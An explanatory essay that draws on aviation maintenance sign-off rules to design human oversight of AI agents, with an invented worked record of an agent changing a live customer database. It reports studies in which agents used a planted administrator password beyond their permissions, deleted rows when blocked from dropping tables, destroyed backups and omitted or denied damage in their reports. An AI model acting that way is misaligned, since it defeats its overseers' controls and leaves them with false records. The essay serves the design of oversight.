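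The inspector also needs a standard that can show the work to be wrong. An inspector asked only whether an aircraft is airworthy is likely to give an opinion, as McDonald's technicians did when they signed. Checking whether the surface moves up when the control moves back gives an answer that doesn't depend on trusting the mechanic. For the refund, the inspector would check the amount, the account it goes to and the rule that permits it.

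Enough time for each check is the easiest of these conditions to promise, but it is also the first to be lost. The nurses' double checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. If checking an agent's request properly took as long, 40 requests would take up more than four hours of a reviewer's day. A company that expects one person to handle 40 requests alongside a full-time job is in effect accepting that most of them will get only a glance.

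The timing of an inspection also matters. In the Australian survey, the ATSB found that the risk of an incident on large airline aircraft, adjusted for the number of people at work, was highest at around 3 a.m. One engineer missed obvious damage inside an engine after 18 hours on duty. Tiredness most affects dull tasks, such as looking for a rare fault.

Even alert people miss things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a particular kind of object in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Someone who inspects the work of good mechanics, or of a good agent, is also looking for something rare, so they may miss a larger share of the errors as the work improves.

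Airport security services respond to this by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures screeners check. This keeps the screeners alert and lets the service measure how many weapons they miss. An operator can do the same with agents' work by occasionally sending the reviewer a request with a known fault, such as a refund to the wrong account. The operator would also need to make sure the system cannot carry out the request, even if the reviewer approves it.

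Planting faults in requests measures the share of faults a reviewer catches, which approval rates don't show. A precise estimate takes a fair number of planted faults. A reviewer who catches 18 out of 20 has a measured rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 68% and 99%. The operator should also count how many sound requests the reviewer refuses, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted fault.

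## Who can sign for an agent's work

Operators can plant faults to learn which reviewers find errors, but someone still has to sign for the work. Aviation law specifies who may sign and what penalties they can face for a false signature, but these rules are written for human signers.

### What stands behind a mechanic's signature

An American mechanic holds a personal certificate from the FAA. Under the eCFR's *Eligibility requirements*, applicants must be at least 18 and pass a set of tests. Under its *Skill requirements*, these include an oral and a practical test.

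Under section 65.81, in the eCFR's *General privileges and limitations*, a certificated mechanic may supervise a job or approve it for return to service only if they have done that work satisfactorily before. A mechanic who is new to the job can qualify by doing it under the direct supervision of someone with experience of that specific operation. Mechanics must also understand the manufacturer's current instructions for the job.

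A mechanic's experience also has to be recent. Section 65.83, which an FAA letter quotes, requires six months of relevant work in the past 24 months, unless the FAA has found the mechanic able to do the job. Supervising maintenance as an executive counts towards the six months, so a mechanic can meet the requirement without recent hands-on work.

The employer then gives its own permission, as airlines do when they list which inspections each inspector may perform. This permission cannot replace the certificate. Under the eCFR's rules, a repair station in the United States may authorise only certificated people to approve its work for return to service.

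Mechanics also risk penalties for falsifying records. Until November 2025, section 43.12 banned false entries in maintenance records. The FAA's *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025) replaced it with section 3.403, which covers most of aviation. Nobody may make an intentionally false statement in a required record or knowingly omit a material fact. The penalty can be a fine or the loss of any FAA certificate the person holds. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, points out that this includes certificates unrelated to the false entry. According to DOM Magazine's *Beyond FAA Enforcement*, the FAA normally revokes all of the mechanic's certificates. The mechanic must wait at least a year to reapply and then retake the tests. Criminal prosecution is also possible.

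The FAA first proposed to ban incorrect statements even when unintentional. Industry groups objected that this would punish honest mistakes and discourage people from reporting safety problems. The FAA narrowed the rule, so an honest error can now lead only to the loss of an approval that depended on it. The objection was reasonable, given how many Australian engineers admitted to correcting a colleague's error without recording it.

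Penalties do less about a false entry that nobody thinks of as a lie, such as the signature for the seals at Eastern.

### Working under someone else's certificate

People without a certificate can also work on aircraft under supervision. Section 43.3(d), in the eCFR's *Persons authorized to perform maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alterations*, lets them do any work their supervisor is authorised to do. The supervisor must personally observe as much of the work as necessary to ensure that it is done properly, and must be "readily available, in person, for consultation". Uncertificated workers may not perform the inspections required by the general operating rules (part 91) or the rules for certain large aircraft (part 125), or any inspection after a major repair or alteration.

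An FAA office asked whether a supervisor could oversee maintenance by video call. In the FAA's *Response to request for interpretation for 14 CFR §43.3(d)* (2024), the agency's lawyers answered that "in person" in the rule means physically present. They reasoned that a supervisor has to be able to notice mistakes and take over, but a remote supervisor sees only what the camera shows and cannot step in. They cited the case of a pilot whose pilot's certificate was suspended after he did maintenance within earshot of qualified mechanics, none of whom was watching him.

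Six weeks later the FAA suspended this interpretation until it issues new guidance. ARSA, the repair-station association, and 15 other groups had asked for the suspension. According to ARSA's *FAA Suspends Problematic Part 43 Interpretation*, they read the rule as letting the certificated person decide how much supervision to give, and thought the FAA should act only if the supervision was insufficient to determine that the work was correct.

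Whichever reading prevails, the supervisor has to see enough to judge the work. Someone who supervises an AI agent by reading its work report is worse off than the mechanic on the video call, because the agent chooses what the report includes. The trajectory or an independent record helps fill in what the report omits. Taking over is harder to arrange, because the supervisor can step in only if the harness pauses before important steps.

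### Mechanic, supervised worker or tool?

The case for letting an agent sign for its work, as a certificated mechanic does, rests on testing. An operator can test an agent on thousands of trial jobs, far more than any examiner gives a mechanic, and the agent does not get tired. If it makes fewer errors than the people who previously did the job, a human signature can seem like a formality.

But the tests measure only skill. A signature also deters carelessness and lying, but only if the signer has something to lose. An agent has no livelihood to lose and cannot pay a fine. But its developer and operator can lose customers, and the person who approved its work can lose the authority to approve more, so any deterrent has to work on them.

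Revoking a certificate is also meant to keep a dishonest or incompetent mechanic away from aircraft. This works well for agents, because when an operator withdraws permission from a model version, every copy stops at once. The record should therefore identify the agent, even though its signature can't count for as much as a mechanic's.

At the other extreme, the agent could count as a tool, like a torque screwdriver. The airline calibrates the screwdriver, and the mechanic who uses it signs for the work and is responsible for the result. This keeps responsibility clear, and it suits short tasks whose results the user can check completely, such as converting a table to another format. It suits long jobs less well, because an agent may make hundreds of choices that its user never sees, whereas the mechanic chooses every bolt to tighten.

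For those longer jobs, the supervised worker is the closest match. The agent does the work, and a person with the right authority watches as much of it as necessary and signs. The main objection is that a supervisor who follows every step might as well do the job. Supervisors should therefore concentrate on the steps that need inspection.

Section 65.81 would also require supervisors to have done the same kind of work themselves, which is awkward because many people use agents for work they can't do. Someone who has never configured a firewall could ask an agent to do it and truthfully sign that they wanted it done, but their signature would be little evidence that the firewall is safe. Someone who knows firewalls would have to sign for its safety.

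### The Linux kernel's rule

Contributors to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change they submit. The line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, on the grounds that only humans can legally certify the statement. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, check the licensing, sign, and take full responsibility for the contribution.

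The agent is therefore legally a tool, but its duties resemble those of a supervised worker. An assistant that looks for bugs should try to reproduce each one that isn't trivial, write a fix, and build and test it. It must state what it could not test, because maintainers, who decide which changes go in, have wasted time on unverified reports. It leaves the result for a person to review and "must never send anything itself".

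Unlike an aircraft mechanic, a Linux kernel contributor has no certificate to lose. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the kernel's policy on AI code came out of a 2025 meeting where maintainers treated human accountability as non-negotiable. Sasha Levin promised to write the policy down but did not commit to enforcing it. Instead, the project relies partly on questioning submitters. Under its guidelines on generated content, they should understand everything they submit and "be able to defend" it. If they can't, maintainers may reject the changes without detailed review. Companies could use the same test, because an approver who can't explain what an agent changed has not reviewed it, even if the form records a review.

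The project has been less settled about disclosure. In February 2026, it asked in its documentation for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version. In July, developers discussed a patch on the Linux kernel mailing list to remove the requirement. By September, the project asked only for the word "LLM" and any specialised analysis tools, and the version of the documentation now on its website has no such line. In separate guidelines on tool-generated content, the project still encourages contributors to describe the tools, prompts, parts affected and testing.

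For a company's own records, the February version is the most useful. If a model version turned out to mishandle time zones, a company that had recorded model versions could recheck only the changes that version had helped with, while one that had recorded only "LLM" would have to recheck every change that any model had helped with.

### A disputed rule at Amazon

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had introduced a stricter rule after a series of outages on its shopping site. According to The Decoder's article on that report, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the rule required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It also says that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool,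 and that none involved AI-written code.

The reported rule is unconfirmed, so it can't serve as an example of senior approval in use. Internal documents do point to some extra checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's account of the documents, in which Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that these were temporary practices for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Both accounts could be true if the checks depended on which system a change affected and applied whether or not the engineer had used AI. That would also be closer to the airline rule, which selects work for inspection by the harm an error could do.

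In the incident that Amazon acknowledges, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than they should have. The engineer could have signed for that change in good faith. A senior engineer's signature would have helped only if that person knew the wiki was outdated or checked the advice against something else.

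### Authorising an agent for one type of task

US rules allow people without a mechanic's certificate to do a few maintenance tasks on their own. Under section 43.3(i), an operator of small passenger aircraft may, with FAA approval, let its pilots remove and refit cabin seats. Each pilot must complete an approved training programme. The operator must also authorise the pilot in writing for each task, so permission to refit seats does not cover work on the controls. It must also provide written procedures for evaluating whether the task was done properly.

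An operator could authorise an agent in the same way. In this invented example, an agent updates the third-party software libraries that an online shop uses.

| Part of the authorisation | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Update third-party libraries, except in the code that handles payments |
| Model | One exact version, and never a name that always points to the newest |
| Tools and access | Edit a separate branch and run tests; no access to the live shop |
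| Instructions | Version 12 of the task instructions and the current library policy |
| Evidence | Correct results on 300 past updates, including 20 that had originally broken the shop |
| Inspection | A person reviews any changed test before the merge |
| Granted by | The engineer responsible for the shop, by name |
| Review | When any line above changes, after an error that reaches customers, and every six months |

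The 300 correct results only make an error rate above 1% unlikely. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right (0.99 to the power of 300). The operator would need about 3,000 correct results to show that a rate above 0.1% is equally unlikely. Both figures assume that the trial jobs resemble the real ones. If a single error could empty customers' accounts, no practical number of trials would justify skipping the inspection.

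A change to the model, tools or instructions calls for a new test because the old results came from the old combination. A mechanic who takes a course keeps their earlier skills, but a new model version may be better at most tasks and worse at this one. Adding a sentence to the instructions can also change how an agent handles a step the sentence doesn't mention. Operators may find retesting after every small edit tedious and put off correcting bad instructions to avoid it. Running the same 300 jobs automatically and having a person look only at results that differ would remove most of that temptation.

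The six-month review covers changes outside the agent. A fixed model doesn't forget how to do a job, but the shop's code and the company's documents change. Amazon's wiki shows why it's important to check that instructions are current, as a mechanic must.

### Who signs the release

The authorisation permits the agent to do the work, and a person still has to release the result. The best candidate is whoever supervised the agent, provided they know the work well enough to have done it and have the authority to refuse. Someone else should inspect the critical steps, so that the supervisor doesn't end up approving their own instructions. Before signing, the supervisor should have seen:

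- the original request, including anything the agent was told to leave alone;
- a list of what changed, taken from an independent record where one exists, with every mismatch explained;
- the result of the functional check, straight from the system that ran it;
- the name and findings of the inspector for each step that needed inspection;
- everything that remains unfinished or untested.

The supervisor doesn't have to read the whole trajectory, but should be able to open it at any step that looks odd. Somebody also needs to have looked at the work itself, unlike the inspector at Boeing's factory, who looked only at the signatures.

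If the agent updates libraries thirty times a day, nobody can review each update this way. Asking a junior colleague to click "approve" each time would add a name to the record, but mainly so that there is someone to blame. The company could instead let updates go live automatically when they pass the functional check and need no inspection. The engineer who granted that authorisation would then answer for every release under it, and should see all the failures and a random sample of the successes.

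The FAA's distinction between lies and mistakes would also suit these signers. A person who knowingly signs for a check that never happened should lose the authority to release work. If a signer saw everything on the list and still missed an error, the company should find out why and decide whether the agent's authorisation needs to change.

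## A worked agent task record: changing a live customer database

Whoever releases an agent's work depends on the record to judge it. In this invented example, an online shop has a database table with one row per customer. The `email_pref` column records whether the customer agreed to receive the newsletter, as "yes" or "no". A new newsletter program needs a true-or-false column called `may_email` instead. An agent has to add `may_email` to the live table, fill it from `email_pref` and then remove `email_pref`.

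This common job is riskier than it looks because the shop stays open throughout. If a customer's email preference is lost, the shop may email them after they opted out, and it can't undo that.

### The task card

Some software companies already have written procedures for jobs like this. The developers of GitLab, a service for storing and building software, follow *Avoiding downtime in migrations* when they change its database. To replace a column, they add the new one, keep the two in sync while copying the data, and make the program ignore the old one before removing it. To drop a column without replacing it, they spread the work over three releases, because running copies of the program keep a list of the columns that existed when they started and can fail if one disappears.

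The shop's card adapts that procedure for an agent.

| Step | What the agent does | What the step needs before it can close |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count the customers and list every program that uses `email_pref` | Evidence only |
| 2 | Add the empty column `may_email` | Evidence only |
| 3 | Set up a database rule that keeps the two columns in sync when a customer joins or changes their mind | Functional check: change a test customer's preference and read both columns |
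| 4 | Copy the preferences of all existing customers | **Independent inspection before step 5** |
| 5 | Switch the shop's programs to `may_email` and make them ignore `email_pref` | Functional check: of two test customers, only the one who agreed gets the newsletter |
| 6 | Watch for programs that still use `email_pref` for 35 days, to include every monthly report | Evidence only |
| 7 | Back up the table and restore the copy on a separate server | Functional check: compare the restored copy with the original |
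| 8 | Remove `email_pref` | **Independent inspection before the command runs** |

Steps 4 and 8 meet the test drawn from the British Airways windscreen accident. Step 8 is hard to reverse. An error in step 4 is easy to correct while the old column exists, but no later step would reveal it. The test customers in step 5 are new, so the rule from step 3 fills in their preferences, and the check in step 5 would pass even if step 4 had copied nothing.

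### A routine entry

Each step gets one entry in the agent task record. This is the entry for step 2.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step and approved instruction | Step 2, card version 3: add an empty true-or-false column called `may_email` |
| Agent and version | Database agent, with the exact versions of its model, harness and instructions |
| State before | 18 columns, none called `may_email` |
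| Action, with its arguments | `ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN may_email boolean`, on the live database |
| State after | 19 columns; `may_email` is empty; the other 18 are unchanged |
| Evidence, and who wrote it | The log line for the command and two descriptions of the table, all written by the database |
| Deviations | None |
| Sign-off | J. Brandt, supervising engineer |
| Inspector | Not required |
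| Finding | Not required |
| Time | Command at 10:04 on 3 March; sign-off at 10:12 |

The harness can fill in most of this by querying the database before and after each command. The agent only has to explain any deviation, and Brandt reads a few lines and signs.

The harness should write each entry as the step happens, because any agent can be cut off before it reports at the end. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave four small language models tasks with hidden hazards on nine database systems, with at most 15 turns per task. They measured damage by comparing the database before and after. In 149 of the 739 runs that caused damage (20%), the agent left no usable account of it. In 123 of those, it wrote no report, nearly always because it ran out of turns. Of the 616 reports that agents did write, 26 were shown to miss or deny the change,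 though the researchers reread only the reports that their scoring program had flagged. Larger models may do better than the four tested.

### A fault in the copy

When step 3 finishes, the table has 212,400 customers. Step 4 has to copy all their preferences, and the rule from step 3 handles anyone who joins later.

The agent selects customers by reusing a condition from the shop's code, `active = true`. This leaves out 3,840 people who still have accounts but have not ordered for two years. The agent then uses the same condition to check its work, counting the customers whose `may_email` is empty. It finds none and reports that it has copied every preference.

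The report is false, but the agent has no sign of this because its check could not have found the missing customers. The inspector, L. Osei, starts from the card and the database log without reading the report. The company has set the log to record how many rows each command changed. The counts for step 4 add up to 208,560, which is 3,840 short of 212,400, so Osei rejects the step. The agent corrects the copy, and Osei reinspects it (the buy-back).

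| Field | First attempt | Corrected work |
|---|---|---|
| Step and approved instruction | Step 4, card version 3: copy the preference of every customer on file at the end of step 3 | Same |
| Agent and version | Same as step 2 | Same |
| State before | `may_email` empty for the 212,400 existing customers | Empty for 3,840 |
| Action, with its arguments | 21 update commands, limited to `active = true` | One update command for every customer with an empty `may_email` |
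| State after | Agent's query: none empty. Inspector's query: 3,840 empty | None empty; other columns unchanged |
| Evidence, and who wrote it | Database log: 208,560 rows changed | Database log: 3,840 rows changed. Inspector's query: old and new columns agree for every customer |
| Deviations | None entered by the agent. Added by the inspector: the copy left out inactive customers | None |
| Inspector | L. Osei | L. Osei |
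| Finding | **Rejected:** 3,840 customers missing | **Accepted** |
| Sign-off | Withheld | J. Brandt, after the inspection |
| Time | Finished 11:20, rejected 11:45 | Finished 14:05, accepted 14:30, signed 14:40 |

The rejected attempt stays in the record alongside the correction so that someone can later check whether the same agent used the same condition in other jobs.

Osei's count worked only because the starting count of 212,400 was right. If the agent had produced that count too, it might have used its usual condition and recorded 208,560. The log would have matched, and an honest inspector would have passed the step. The harness should therefore run a fixed counting query that the agent did not write.

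Matching totals are also not enough to accept the corrected work. The agent could have changed the right number of rows but put "true" in all of them, so Osei compares the two columns customer by customer at the reinspection.

### Why the inspection comes before the old column goes

Osei can make that comparison only while both columns exist. If the agent had removed `email_pref` first, the table would show 3,840 customers with no preference and no record of which ones had refused the newsletter. Someone could still recover the preferences from a backup, but only after noticing that they were missing.

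Databases offer little protection against a mistake like this by default. In one part of their study, Kaya and colleagues used scripts instead of agents to make the same set of mistakes in PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Without a backup, every completed removal, mass deletion, mass overwrite and damaging change to a table's structure permanently destroyed protected data. With the minimum backup that each system's documentation describes, they recovered all of it. They took the backup just before the mistake, and no customers changed anything in between, so a real company would usually also need a log of later changes.

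The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. Agents on default settings permanently lost protected data in 392 runs. In 215 of these, the agent destroyed only a backup copy stored beside the original. The study cites two real cases from 2026. At DataTalks.Club, a coding agent deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots, and at PocketOS, an agent deleted a storage volume containing the database and its backups. In both cases, the hosting provider recovered the data from copies the agent could not reach.

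The shop can enforce the order of the steps by denying the agent's account permission to remove columns until an inspector has accepted step 4 and approved the command for step 8. But an agent may try to get around this restriction. Kaya's team planted an administrator's password in one of the tables. Restricted agents saw it in 106 runs and used it in 24. In 18 of those 24 runs, the user had asked the agent to add a column, which its own account was not allowed to do, and nobody had authorized it to use the administrator's access.

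Blocking one command can also leave another way to do the same damage. When the database blocked agents from emptying or removing a table to free up space, some deleted its rows instead. An agent that can't remove `email_pref` could still overwrite every value in it. The agent's account should therefore lose permission to change that column directly as soon as step 5 is finished, so that only the rule from step 3 can write to it.

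At step 8, Osei checks that the command names the right column and database, that nothing has used the column for 35 days, and that the restored backup is from the same day. Brandt then lets the harness run the command.

### The release, with one item deferred

> **Release: customer email preferences, 9 April**
>
> All eight steps followed card version 3 except step 4, where the agent has corrected the deviation. L. Osei accepted step 4 on reinspection. At step 8, she approved the command before it ran and confirmed the result afterwards. No known problems affect customers or the newsletter. The programs still contain the line that makes them ignore `email_pref`. Its removal is deferred, and it does no harm in the meantime. R. Lind will remove it after the May release, and no later than 30 June. J. Brandt, the supervising engineer, signed for this work only.

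The entries follow the American airworthiness release, with a line added for deferred work. Brandt signs because she supervised the agent and knows the work.

The deferred item has an earliest date as well as a deadline, an idea taken from GitLab. GitLab's developers must state in every ignore rule the software release and the date after which they may remove it. If they removed a rule too early, one update could contain both the rule and its removal, and running programs might fail. If the deferred item had only a deadline, an agent might remove the line on the first day.

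A release protects less here than it does for an aircraft, because the shop's database is in use throughout and its customers depend on the new column from step 5. Most of the protection comes from the two points where the agent must stop. The release mainly confirms that every item still open has an owner.

### Two proposals from 2026

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes a way to make an agent stop before a dangerous action. The agent can plan as it likes but has no power to carry out certain designated actions. To perform one, it works through four stages:

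1. The agent declares the action to a central program, the hub, which returns a random identifier and a list of the statements it needs.
2. The agent collects each statement from an independent system, which checks one fact and signs the result together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks that the signatures are genuine, that the statements belong to this action and have not expired, and that none is missing. It then applies a fixed rule to the facts and refuses unless the rule permits the action.
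4. If it does, the hub performs the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so, and logs the decision.

For step 8, the backup system could sign a statement that the restore worked, a database checker could sign that the two columns agree, and the inspector could sign that step 4 passed. The agent couldn't forge these statements or reuse ones from last month's job. The hub also issues a signed receipt for each action it permits. Later actions can require receipts from earlier ones, so the agent couldn't skip from step 3 to step 8.

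Salfeld-Nebgen built a working prototype and illustrates the method with software releases and prescriptions for a controlled drug. He reports no measurements, so it is unknown how often the method would stop a bad action or delay a good one. He acknowledges that a signature proves only who made a statement. If the database checker used `active = true`, it would mistakenly sign a statement that no preference was missing. The company still has to choose which actions to designate. A fact can also change between the check and the action, although a short expiry time limits this risk.

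The second proposal, *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), deals with the end of a task. It starts from the rule that an agent never certifies its own work as complete. Its system, TaskVM, is for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. The user states what should change and what must stay the same, and a separate verifier checks both against new screenshots. The task fails if the agent makes the requested change but also changes something the user wanted to keep. The "other columns unchanged" lines in the shop's record serve the same purpose.

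TaskVM also sorts actions by how far someone can undo them. Some, such as clearing a draft, are fully reversible. Others can only be compensated for, as when someone sends a correction after a mistaken message, and some are final. The system shows the user which kind each action is, so that they don't expect an "undo" button to reverse more than it can.

Yang and colleagues tested TaskVM on 36 tasks against an agent that worked directly from screenshots and one that first wrote a plan.

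| | TaskVM | Direct agent | Agent with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that passed every check | 21 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Average share of checks passed | 87% | 76% | 74% |
| Average time per task | 9.2 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |

A lead of three tasks out of 36 could easily be due to chance, and TaskVM took more than twice as long as the direct agent. Some of the extra time went into building a control panel for each task rather than verification. The agent and the verifier ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may have made some of the same mistakes.

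In a separate study, 37 people supervised recorded agent runs through both TaskVM and an ordinary chat window. They trusted TaskVM more (5.5 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale) and felt better able to recover from errors (5.6 against 4.6). But at the point where they stepped in, their interventions succeeded equally often, in 12 of 35 cases with each. The researchers take this as a sign that the tasks were equally hard with both, not as a test of the interface. Still, the study is stronger evidence that people like such a system than that it helps them catch more errors.

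A verifier that reads the screen would probably have missed the fault in the shop's copy. If the shop's customer page hides inactive accounts, as its code does, every preference it shows would be correct. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a screen can't prove what is in the system behind it.

The two methods would work well together, with signed statements before step 8 and a separate verifier after each step. The shop would still need someone to choose evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's assumptions, as Osei did when she checked the log.

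### What the inspections cost

Inspecting only two of the eight steps saves time but leaves six steps with less protection. A rough estimate for 100 such jobs shows what the choice depends on, with these invented assumptions:

- An inspection takes 15 minutes.
- The agent makes an error in 2% of steps, which is 16 errors in 800 steps.
- An inspector catches 80% of the errors that reach them.
- In the six steps without an inspection, functional checks and later steps reveal three-quarters of the errors anyway.

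| Per 100 jobs | Inspecting steps 4 and 8 | Extra for inspecting the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's time | 50 hours | 150 hours |
| Errors left for the inspector to find | 4 | 3 |
| Errors the inspector catches | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Time per error caught | About 16 hours | About 63 hours |

The extra inspections cost about four times as much per error caught, and most of those errors do little harm or are easy to reverse. If the extra work also lowered the inspector's catch rate from 80% to 60%, the number of errors missed at steps 4 and 8 would double, from 0.8 to 1.6 per 100 jobs.

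The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If the functional checks and later steps revealed only a quarter of the errors, the extra inspections would catch about seven, taking 21 hours per error caught. Inspecting everything would then be nearly as efficient as inspecting only the two critical steps. A company therefore needs to know that its functional checks work before it relies on them to shorten the list.

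Waiting for an inspector can take longer than the inspection. If each inspection waits an hour for a free inspector, two inspections delay the job by two hours, and eight delay it by a full working day. Such delays hardly matter for a job that takes five weeks, but they may determine whether an agent is worth using for a job it could finish in ten minutes.

### Agents without an approved manual

The main objection to this design is that aircraft mechanics follow a manual that the manufacturer wrote, tested and got approved, while agents often decide on their steps as they go. When they do, the instruction field in the record would have nothing to refer to, and an inspector would have no standard for judging the work.

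This objection is weaker for jobs that recur. Many companies change database columns, update libraries and grant access every week, and they can write the procedure down once. They can also improve it, as airlines do. After an incident on its live service, GitLab expanded its explanation of why developers should ignore a column before dropping it, according to its *Update "Avoiding downtime in migrations" docs*.

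Agents may not follow a written procedure, just as a third of the technicians in the European survey had not followed theirs. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents, found that agents complied more often than not, but that compliance split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and ones they almost never followed. A company should therefore find out which lines of its card an agent tends to ignore, and have the harness enforce those.

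For a new kind of job, the agent could write the card itself. It would first investigate with read-only access, then propose its steps. A person who knows the work would approve the plan and decide which steps need inspection. The harness would then record every departure from the plan.

Those departures would be frequent. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write a plan and then carry it out, with nothing forcing them to follow it. Agents completed the planned steps in order in between 12% and 68% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. They did so less often when plans were longer. On software repairs with plans of eight to ten steps, about the length of the shop's card, two models kept to the plan in 6% of runs and another did in 21%. A single missing step counted as a failure, but extra actions between steps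 did not.

When the researchers built the structure of the plan into the program that ran the agent, the steps could no longer drift from it. The success rate rose from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks, but only from 36% to 44% on software repairs. A harness could do the same with a task card by giving the agent each step only after the previous one has closed.

Holding an agent rigidly to a plan is risky because the plan may be wrong. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which coding agents repaired software under different plans, or none. A standard plan helped all four models, and repeating it every five steps helped most of them a little more. But agents did worse with a plan that lacked an important step than with no plan. Each model also consistently fixed between 4 and 16 of the 497 bugs only when it worked without the standard plan.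 In the cases the researchers read, the agent followed the plan's instruction to write a test that reproduced the bug, but it wrote a wrong test and then kept changing its repair to satisfy that test. The models were older and mostly weaker than today's best, so newer ones may produce different numbers, but a stronger agent can still receive a bad plan.

The agent needs some freedom to depart from the plan, and how it handles a departure should depend on what the departure affects. If it copies preferences in batches of 5,000 instead of 10,000, it only needs to note the change in the record. If it wants to change which customers the copy covers, it should stop and ask, because that changes the result. Any departure in a step that needs inspection should go to the inspector.

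The harness will not detect all of these departures. It can detect a delete command in a step that should only update, but `active = true` looks like an ordinary detail of an update. The agent did not record it as a deviation because it treated it as routine. An inspector can catch it only by comparing the result with the words "every customer" in the approved plan.

An agent can't usefully plan some work at the start. When it looks for the cause of a slow website, for example, it has to follow whatever it finds. The company can let the agent read logs and run harmless tests freely while the harness keeps the record. It can require a card only when the agent proposes to change something, because by then the agent knows enough to write one.

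A newly approved plan is still weaker than an aircraft manual, because nobody has yet learned from its failures. The shop can start to improve its plan after this job by adding two lines to version 4 of its card: the copy must include inactive customers, and the starting count must come from the harness.
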